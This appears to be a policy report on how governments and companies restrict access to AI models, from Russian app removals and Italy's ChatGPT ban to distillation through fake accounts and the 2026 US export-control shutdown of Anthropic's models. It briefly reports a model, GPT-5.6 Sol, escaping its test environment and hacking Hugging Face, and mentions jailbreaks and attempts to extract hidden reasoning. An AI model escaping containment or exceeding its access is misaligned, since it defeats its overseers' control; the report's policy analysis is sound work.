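Removing an app from a country's store stops new installations and updates there. The loss of updates takes longer to have an effect, but it matters a great deal for VPNs, because services in Russia keep working by issuing an update soon after each new block. An installed copy that can't update works only until the filter can recognise it, so network blocking and store removal strengthen each other. When Apple removed its app in October 2024, the VPN developer Amnezia wrote that it had got past blocks on protocols and servers but could do nothing against Apple (AppleCensorship, *Apple Tightens Censorship of VPN Apps in Russia’s App Store*, 2024). However, Amnezia later released a second app that accepted the same subscriptions.

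A chatbot app goes out of date more slowly because the model runs on the operator's computers. The operator can improve the model without updating the app on the phone, so an old copy may keep giving access to each new model for months.

Removing an app from a store stops its updates but usually leaves installed copies working. The stores' owners can also interfere with those copies. When Apple removed the Russian state's messenger, Max, in June 2026, it also cut off the notifications that tell iPhone users about calls and messages. In April Google's security software warned Android users that the app of ZoogVPN, a service popular in Russia, was malicious, advised them to delete it and withdrew its permissions. ZoogVPN's developers called this a possible false alarm, and nobody has shown that it was connected to Russia's orders.

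Removal applies only in the country that demands it, so a person whose store account belongs to another country can still install the app. Nobody has published a count of the Russians or Chinese who have such accounts. Removing an app also normally leaves its website available. When Google removed VKontakte's apps in July 2026, VKontakte directed users to its Russian web address, according to Xinhua's *Major Russian social media apps removed from Google Play Store* (2026).

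None of these figures measures how much people use the apps. GreatFire and Apple count every app equally, whether it has ten users or ten million, though GreatFire reports that at least a third of the VPN apps missing in Russia were among the 200 most popular. Users in Russia downloaded VPN apps from Google's store 35.7 million times in the year to March 2026, according to Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026), but no comparable figure for iPhones has appeared.

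Russia would be a good place to measure the effect of store removals. Apple has removed hundreds of apps there and Google very few, while iPhone and Android owners face the same blocked websites and network filters. If iPhone owners used VPNs much less than Android owners of similar age and income, the removals would be the likely reason. The Levada Center already asks Russians whether they use a VPN, and would only need to add a question about which phone they have.

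## Chatbots blocked by country: Italy's ChatGPT ban and the Chinese market

On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's public release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models, and it opened an investigation under the European Union's data protection law. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so the order worked as a ban. OpenAI complied by blocking visitors with Italian internet addresses, and reopened the service on 28 April after responding to the authority's concerns.

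Withdrawing the licence of a popular hosted model would look much like Italy's order against ChatGPT, although that order was not a licensing decision. Only OpenAI ran the model, and it obeyed. The order did not apply to users who got around the block. OpenAI had good reason to obey, because the same law applies throughout the EU and it wanted to keep serving users in the other member states.

### Italian programmers during the ban

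The ban began without warning and applied only in Italy, which made it a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who use GitHub, a code-hosting site that keeps a public, timestamped record of much of the work on it. They measured how Italian output changed from the working days before the ban to those after it, then subtracted the change in the other two countries. Anything that affected all three countries, such as the approach of Easter, should cancel out.

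Programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were half as likely as usual to publish a release (a finished version of a program) on the first two working days of the ban, but then returned to normal. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people lost time looking for ways round the ban and soon found them.

This result was fragile. Only about 2.4% of these programmers publish a release on a given day, and the sample included roughly 960 Italians with an affiliation, so the halving means about 23 missing releases over two days. Broader measures of the same people's activity did not change significantly, nor did any measure for Italians without an affiliation.

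A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a study of more than 36,000 programmers that added Spain and used broader measures of output. This time they found no overall effect of the ban on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue, such as a bug report. Less experienced programmers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something for two working days, and then the gain shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's wrong answers. That may have been true of the models of early 2023, but it is a poor guide to the effect of withdrawing a model today.

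Both versions report the same evidence on circumvention. Google searches for VPNs in Italy jumped on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, and fell back over the next three days. On the Monday, they were 52.2 percentage points higher than searches in other EU countries would have predicted. Google scales its search index so that the busiest day in the chosen period scores 100, so the rise was about half the height of that peak, not half of all Italian searches. The average rise over the whole working week was 20.6 points.

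Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted users of Tor, a network that hides people's location by passing their traffic through several volunteers' computers. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for a website or censor to recognise, rose by about 9%, while ordinary use hardly changed.

Falling searches may show that Italians had found a way in, as Kreitmeir and Raschky believe, but people would also stop searching if they gave up or switched to another tool. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. Neither paper has data on ChatGPT use from Italy, so neither can give a circumvention rate or a net reduction in access. The later study also covers only the four working days before the Easter holiday, which is too short to show how people would respond to a ban lasting years.

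### China's registration of public AI services

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) explain in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that every public chatbot service in China must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. The product must then display its filing number. The provider is responsible for the model's answers and training data and for labelling AI-generated content, and the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist the provider. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Although China calls this a filing, it is effectively a provider licence, because a company can't launch without it.

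China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. About two weeks earlier, Apple had removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told developers that such services needed a permit. Many of the apps were front ends that sent users' questions to OpenAI's models, so their developers had little prospect of getting one. Large Chinese companies waited to open their chatbots to the public. Baidu had released Ernie Bot to a limited group by invitation in March, and it opened the service to everyone on 31 August.

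Compliance among domestic companies appears to be high, mainly because they have offices, staff and bank accounts in China that the regulator can reach, unlike the VPN companies that ignored Russia's letters in 2019. The displayed registration number also makes the rule easier to enforce, since an app reviewer, customer or competitor can spot an unregistered service without testing the model. Adult sites with age checks lost customers to sites without them, but the Great Firewall keeps out most foreign rivals, so companies that register don't lose customers to those that haven't.

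Unlike China's VPN permit, its chatbot licence lets providers offer most of what customers want, such as help with homework, code or letters. The regulator has approved enough models to make applying worthwhile.

The compliance rate is unknown because nobody has published the number of services that should have filed. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who want more regulation in the United States, cite the Chinese system as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The 700 filings support their claim, but a count of approved models doesn't measure how many products companies delayed or abandoned.

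The system is weaker evidence that a licence could keep dangerous abilities contained. The assessment largely concerns a model's output to the public, including on political subjects, and the 2023 rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights. A person who downloads them and runs the model at home is not offering a service and so does not have to register it.

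### Scientists who use ChatGPT where it is not available

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic refuse customers in China. The Chinese authorities have not approved these companies' services, and in 2023 they told large technology companies not to offer ChatGPT. In its early months, ChatGPT required a phone number and an internet address from a permitted country. In July 2024 OpenAI took further steps to block software in unsupported countries from connecting to its models. Anthropic also refuses to sell to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

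These restrictions did not keep ChatGPT out of Chinese science, according to Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. ChatGPT at the time overused some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and avoided others. They then applied the classifier to preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints. The figure was 22.29% for preprints from China and 11.07% for those from countries where ChatGPT was legally available.

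The classifier wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT's release, but the error rates in restricted and unrestricted countries were too close to explain an 11-point gap. Relying on abstracts is a bigger problem. A Chinese biologist has more reason than a British one to have ChatGPT polish an English abstract, while the British one may use it only for code, which the classifier can't detect. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Among these, use was still higher in the restricted countries, but only by about two points.

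The classifier detects a style of writing, so it doesn't show who used the model or which model they used. A Chinese scientist may have paid an editing company abroad that used ChatGPT, in which case the scientist did not circumvent the block. Some authors may have used other models with a similar style, but these probably account for little of the Chinese use. That use was already high before Ernie Bot opened to the public, and even a year later about 90% of Google searches for such models were for ChatGPT.

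Bao and colleagues also looked at the ten weeks to 5 February 2023, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public. Preprints from restricted countries showed no significantly lower use than others, which they count as evidence that the restrictions failed. However, hardly anyone was using ChatGPT for abstracts yet. Their baseline estimate for biology and medicine in those weeks was 2.6%, barely above the roughly 2% of abstracts that the classifier flagged by mistake. With so little use to compare, they could not have detected a difference in access.

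Even with these doubts, the later figures make it unlikely that the restriction kept most Chinese scientists out. But scientists are unusually well placed to get around a block because they often know English and have ties abroad, like the people Roberts found getting past the firewall. The study has no figures for the rest of the population, and its percentages are shares of papers, not of people who wanted ChatGPT.

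### Resellers and the models they deliver

Many people in restricted countries reach foreign models through resellers, so the models' operators see only the resellers' accounts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies resellers that serve restricted regions and do not disclose where their answers come from. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit such reselling.

Zhang and colleagues began with papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects whose published code used commercial language models, and 21 of them (23%) connected to at least one such reseller. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new resellers. In total they found 17 resellers and 187 papers, most of the papers by authors at institutions in places such as China. The 23% is more informative than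 the count of 187 papers, which has no clear denominator.

The resellers would be difficult to license. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17, and only one reseller had a valid corporate registration in China. Four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. This shows that the trade is unstable but doesn't suggest it is disappearing, since new resellers are easy to set up.

Customers often can't tell what they have bought. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three popular resellers by comparing their answers with the characteristic answers of known models. Eleven failed the identity test, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when accessed through Google, while the model the resellers sold under the same name scored about 37%. Some offerings were more likely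 than the official model to give harmful answers, and others were less likely.

This kind of identification is probabilistic, and three resellers chosen partly for their popularity can't represent the whole market. But the results complicate any estimate of circumvention. A customer who pays for GPT-5 and receives a cheaper model hasn't got round the restriction, although a survey would count them as if they had. In the terms used for the town of 10,000, they count as displacement if the substitute does the same job, and as net reduction if it doesn't.

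This fraud has a small benefit for a regulator worried about dangerous abilities. Someone who wants a restricted model's help with a cyberattack may end up paying for a much weaker one. But the regulator can't rely on this, because a serious buyer can test the answers and switch suppliers.

Large companies also get round the restrictions. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that several Chinese companies, including the payments firm Ant, had been using workarounds to access Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

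### Fraudulent accounts and distillation

Reselling access to a model gives others its answers, but distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also transfer part of its ability. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. If a competitor does this without permission, the operator can later close every account involved, but the competitor still has the trained model.

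Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Resellers ran the accounts in networks, one of which operated more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' questions. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site.

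In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* puts the alleged activity at 28.8 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) between April and June. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) then gave much higher figures and named seven Chinese companies.

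| Company | Period | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
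| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

SenseTime, the seventh company, bought saved conversations with Claude from data sellers. It didn't need an account to get them, so banning its accounts would not have cut off the supply.

The figures can't show how fast distillation is growing. They cover periods of different lengths and include only what Anthropic detected, so some of the rise may come from better detection. They also come from a company that competes with those it accuses and supports US export controls against China. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some of the earlier cases, information from other companies. Even if the totals are too high by half, they show very heavy use from a country where the model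 is not on sale.

Fraudulent accounts are difficult to spot individually. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each, which a busy company's software could easily send. The fraud was easier to detect by comparing accounts, because thousands of similar requests focused on a few valuable skills, such as programming and using software tools. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another group.

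Anthropic also tries to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Competitors particularly want the reasoning Claude works through before answering, because it teaches a model how to solve problems as well as what the answers are. Anthropic therefore shows customers only a summary of it. One company tested more than 12,000 ways of extracting the full reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

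How much distillation contributed to the strength of Chinese models is disputed. Anthropic wrote in February that their progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser think that US restrictions on chips pushed Chinese companies to develop cheaper methods of their own. Settling this would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers, since the number of exchanges doesn't measure their effect, and only the accused companies could easily make that comparison. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation brought large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that a distilled model can become better at dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied answers contain little on those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything.

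This finding matters for licensing because even if a regulator required an operator to block answers about pathogens, and the operator did so perfectly, a competitor could still improve its own model's dangerous abilities by copying harmless answers about programming. The competitor's model would not acquire the operator's safeguards this way. If the competitor then published its weights, as several of the accused companies have done with their models, people outside any country's licensing system could use the model.

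Safeguards still made some difference. Zhipu wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. A licence that set the same minimum standard for every operator would leave fewer weakly protected models to switch to, but only in the countries that adopted it.

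Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. It says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 in ten days, and that the customers included engineers building a system for a Chinese police force and a user who was probably connected to the Chinese military. If this is right, these people were unknowingly using a model that Anthropic refused to sell them and China had not approved. A filing number shows which model a company registered, but it doesn't prove that the same model answered the customer.

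### Identity checks by model operators

Anthropic has responded partly by verifying some users' identities. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, the user presents an original government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live photo of their face. An outside company, Persona, compares the two and stores the images. The check usually takes less than five minutes. Anthropic's systems can require it when they detect signs of resale or of use from a country such as China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail.

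The identity check works best against accounts that fraudsters create in bulk with invented names and stolen bank cards. A network of 5,000 such accounts would need 5,000 identity documents and matching faces. The check works much less well against a real person who passes it and then sells access, because it identifies who opened the account, who may not be the person writing the questions. It also misses a fraudster who steals an honest company's credentials, since that company would pass. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reselling business through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. Anthropic would learn nothing from identity checks on the shell company's customers, because MiniMax would be doing the checking.

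Resale also spreads the cost of the check over many users. Suppose a reseller spends $50 to get an account that passes, and the account then handles 850 requests a day, as Alibaba's accounts did on average at their peak. If the account survives for 30 days, the check adds about 0.2 cents to the cost of each request. If Anthropic closes it after one day, the check adds about 6 cents. An individual who paid the same $50 and asked ten questions a day for a month would pay about 17 cents a question. The check therefore deters individuals more than resellers, and it hurts resellers mainly when the operator closes their accounts quickly.

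The check also excludes some honest users, because Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital driving licences and temporary paper documents. Others may not want to link a passport to their conversations with a chatbot, or may have been flagged only because they use a VPN for privacy. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the data collected can include a template of the user's facial geometry, and that users have criticised Persona's retention of data and its ties to the investor Peter Thiel. An Anthropic spokesman said the policy applied to a small subset of users with flagged accounts and gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic's description of the check doesn't give the number of people who have had to take it, honest users who failed or gave up, or resellers it stopped.

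A stricter approach is to approve customers before they get any access. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public. Some attempts may have gone undetected, but resellers are easier to spot when there are only a few known customers. The drawback is that nobody else can use the model.

An operator that checks only flagged accounts also doesn't know the nationality of most of its users. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny two models to all foreign nationals. The company could not identify those users in time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

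## US government control over the release of frontier models in 2026

Donald Trump campaigned on repealing Joe Biden's executive order on AI and repealed it after returning to office. The administration's attitude began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to hack into computer systems. By July the government had made Anthropic withdraw its two best models and delayed OpenAI's next one.

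On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the government examine new models before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a voluntary 30-day review of a model's cyber abilities, with a fuller framework due by 1 August. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what one section of the order authorises, so officials could still restrict a model under some other law, and they did so ten days after the order was signed.

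### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to put Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. Fortune (2026) adds that they applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls could apply inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country.

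The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the safeguards at issue limited Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, including finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

Anthropic switched both models off for all customers the same night. A US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Earlier US export controls aimed at China's AI industry had mainly restricted chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of some models' weights, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

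The ban on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. On 1 July, Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote about its reversal, but they give neither the exact date nor any conditions that Anthropic had to meet. They mention no reversal for Mythos 5, whose return would have mattered less to the public because in September Anthropic still described its Mythos models as closed to general users.

### Why the shutdown worked

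Anthropic had strong reasons to obey. Its headquarters, executives and bank accounts are in the United States, and a wilful breach of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. By contrast, the VPN companies that ignored Russia's letters in 2019 risked losing only their Russian customers. Anthropic also ran both models itself, so it could turn them off without help from a telecommunications operator or an app store.

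Users had no obvious way around the June 2026 shutdown. During Italy's 2023 ban, people there could still try to reach ChatGPT through a VPN. Fable 5 was off in every country, so a VPN was useless and resellers had nothing to sell. The circumvention rate must have been close to zero. Rivals who had already trained their own models on Claude's answers kept whatever abilities they had gained.

But the shutdown was so complete because Anthropic did more than the government had asked. In its letter, the government demanded that foreigners lose access and Americans keep it. Even if Anthropic had been able to separate the two groups, foreigners could have borrowed an American's account or bought access through a reseller, as many people in China already did. The episode is therefore strong evidence that the US government can turn off a hosted model run by an American company, but much weaker evidence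 that it can reserve such a model for approved users.

Lawful users lost access to the models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's objection to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow potential jailbreak. Anthropic added that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. This argument has some force, since testers have found ways around the safeguards of most leading models. But it depends on the jailbreak being narrow, which outsiders can't check without the details. Both sides had a good reason to keep the details private while the method still worked.

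Unlike Instagram users in China in 2014, customers who lost access to Fable 5 had a good substitute, Opus 4.8. They could switch to it the same evening with the same account, and they lost only the difference in quality between the two models, which was probably small for many everyday tasks.

### The trouble with "foreign national"

Anthropic's statement refers to "foreign nationals", while Axios refers to "foreign persons". Under the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who isn't a US citizen, permanent resident, refugee or other protected immigrant. In ordinary speech, a foreign national is anyone who isn't a citizen. Millions of people with green cards would be free to use Fable 5 under the regulatory definition of "foreign person" but barred under the ordinary meaning of "foreign national". A company facing criminal penalties will tend to choose the broader reading.

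An AI company doesn't know enough about its users to apply either meaning. An account usually has an email address, a payment card and perhaps a phone number, none of which proves citizenship. Anthropic asks some flagged accounts for photo ID, but most American driving licences don't show whether the holder is a citizen. Checking citizenship is even harder when the customer is a business. If a bank builds Fable 5 into an app, Anthropic sees the bank's requests but not who typed them, so the bank would have to establish the nationality of its own customers.

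Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the ban also locked most engineers at American labs out of their own best models. They cite the think tank MacroPolo's finding that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. Their argument overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens and others hold green cards. Still, a rule that barred even a fifth of a company's engineers from using its main product would seriously disrupt its work, including fixing jailbreaks.

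Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, and a foreign intelligence service can steal an American's password. The administration apparently filtered users by nationality because export law, which deals with foreigners, was the tool it had. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their models down. Lieu's office said in its announcement that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic.

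### Whether users moved to open-weight models

On 13 June, the day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone download, change and sell it. Z.ai advertised the model as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

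Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three announcements as responses to the ban. Sakana's slogan clearly was one, but Z.ai couldn't have trained GLM-5.2 on such short notice, so the ban can at most have changed when Z.ai released the model and how it advertised it. The announcements show that competitors saw an opportunity, but not how many customers switched to them.

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and a majority in 2026, at roughly 61% of usage among the top models. The change took about a year and a half, and nearly all of that time came before the ban. The figures don't show what happened between 12 June and the return of Fable 5.

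The 61% is also a share of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so one company running an automated program overnight can outweigh thousands of people asking questions. It covers only the top models on one platform, whose customers are mostly developers willing to switch models to save money. It excludes people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps.

Daily traffic figures for June could settle whether the ban pushed users to Chinese models. The best approach would be to compare GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 and the leading models from OpenAI and Google, first after Fable 5 disappeared and again after it returned. A rise in GLM-5.2's traffic wouldn't be enough, because a new model attracts people who want to try it. If most of Fable 5's traffic went to Opus 4.8 and then went back, the ban moved little traffic to open-weight models. If GLM-5.2 gained far more users than earlier Z.ai models had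 at launch and kept them through July, Graylin and Rosenwasser would be right. They don't make this comparison, so their claim remains a guess.

If Anthropic is right about the fraudulent accounts, Z.ai itself was still distilling Claude that summer.

The ban may have done slower damage to trust. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a government that loses access overnight will look for models the supplier can't withdraw, such as open-weight ones. Even the American defence contractor Palantir published a post urging customers around the world to consider open-weight models. The argument is plausible, but some of the examples came too early to support it. The developers of Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think adopted Qwen in 2025, before any American model had disappeared in this way.

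### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. It had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and on 26 June it announced a preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI wrote that the government had requested this and had been told who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

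The general public therefore waited about 12 days. The delay disrupted users much less than the withdrawal of Fable 5 did, because nobody relied on GPT-5.6 yet. It also avoided the question of nationality, since OpenAI could choose each partner individually.

However, delaying a release protects only against misuse by customers. Lieu's office reports that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped from its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the model host. This kind of problem can occur even if no customer has access to a model, because the company has to run the model to test it.

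In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. More than two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts the public still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

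The secrecy makes the system hard to evaluate. Calculating a provider compliance rate requires knowing how many companies the rule covers, and only people who have seen the framework could count them. A smaller developer may not know whether the rule covers its next model. Outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treated GPT-5.6 more gently than Fable 5 because it was safer, because OpenAI had consulted them first, or because they were on better terms with OpenAI.

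On 4 August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its oversight of AI models. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) criticizes unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging a model's risk. In the letter itself (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), the senators ask whether the administration will use export controls against foreigners inside the United States, and how that would fit existing law and the June order. They also ask which officials make the decisions, and list seven agencies and White House offices that might be involved, including the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency.

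### Licensing without a statute

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system that Congress never created. He says the president now sets the standards a frontier model must meet, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may have it. Conner accepts that no single step created the system. The ban on Fable 5 showed other companies what could happen to them, and OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks later. Conner writes that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that don't cooperate.

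If the government would have imposed export controls on GPT-5.6 had OpenAI refused, then OpenAI needed permission and the word "licence" fits, regardless of any promise in the order of 2 June. Nobody outside the administration knows whether it would have. OpenAI also had its own reasons to agree, since it sells to the government and a 12-day delay did it little harm. But Altman's tweet reads like a complaint from someone who did not feel free to refuse. By December, journalists who follow AI policy were describing government approval before release as the administration's current approach.

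The Commerce Department can argue that the export control law Congress passed in 2018 gives it power over hosted models. The administration's legal position is weaker on the approval of GPT-5.6, for which it cited no law. If a company sued, a court could rule on whether the 2018 law covers hosted models. It would be much harder for a court to review the GPT-5.6 approval, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge.

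Conner worries most that a president could abuse secret rules. A president could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and the Center for American Progress is a political opponent of the administration, but the government's dispute with Anthropic makes them harder to dismiss. Since February the Defense Department had been fighting in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. A company in such a dispute can't easily tell whether a decision about its models was made for security or in retaliation.

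The administration has published little of its security case, so the best statements of it come from others. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the ban, grant that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give an attacker real advantages against fragile banks and infrastructure if its guardrails failed. If officials believed this was about to happen, waiting months for Congress would have been reckless. Conner also concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

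That argument supports an emergency stop of a few weeks while a company repairs a fault, but it doesn't justify keeping the standards for approving the next model secret. Officials could publish the abilities that trigger a review, the time limit and the route of appeal without revealing how anyone got past Fable 5's safeguards. Conner proposes something close to this, with a temporary power to restrict a model, mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to override the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, took a similar position in a June essay, endorsing binding tests before release and a government power to block unsafe models.

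### Three bills in Congress

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Three later proposals would leave stronger state laws in place and set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer).

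| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who checks the model | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations |
| Release | Needs approval | Must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |
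| Use inside the company | Approval applies to release | Government tests before internal use | The developer's own safety framework must cover it (July text) |
| Publishing weights | Presumably needs approval, as a form of release | Presumably needs testing, as a form of deployment | Counts as a change that requires a new risk assessment (July text) |

Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a full provider licence. In the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff presents it as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Under a licence, a model stays unreleased until somebody approves it, whereas a power to block lets the company go ahead unless somebody objects in time. This difference matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. A licence is safer, but it also gives a hostile government an easy way to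 punish a company by doing nothing.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

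Its rules on internal use are the strictest of the three. Government staff would test a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol before the company used it for its own work, and therefore before any customer had access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The June letter to Anthropic also restricted internal use, but by nationality. It barred foreign staff, such as a Canadian engineer, from using Fable 5 but did not limit what American staff could do with it.

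Under the 22 July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to verify AI models. This version carries the name of the Republican Jay Obernolte, although he has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if it approved a model that later proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the organisations a reason to be strict, though developers may still prefer whichever one is most lenient.

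The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties depend on a company's size, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. The figures for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The framework must set out how the company decides whether to use a model internally, but the company makes that decision itself.

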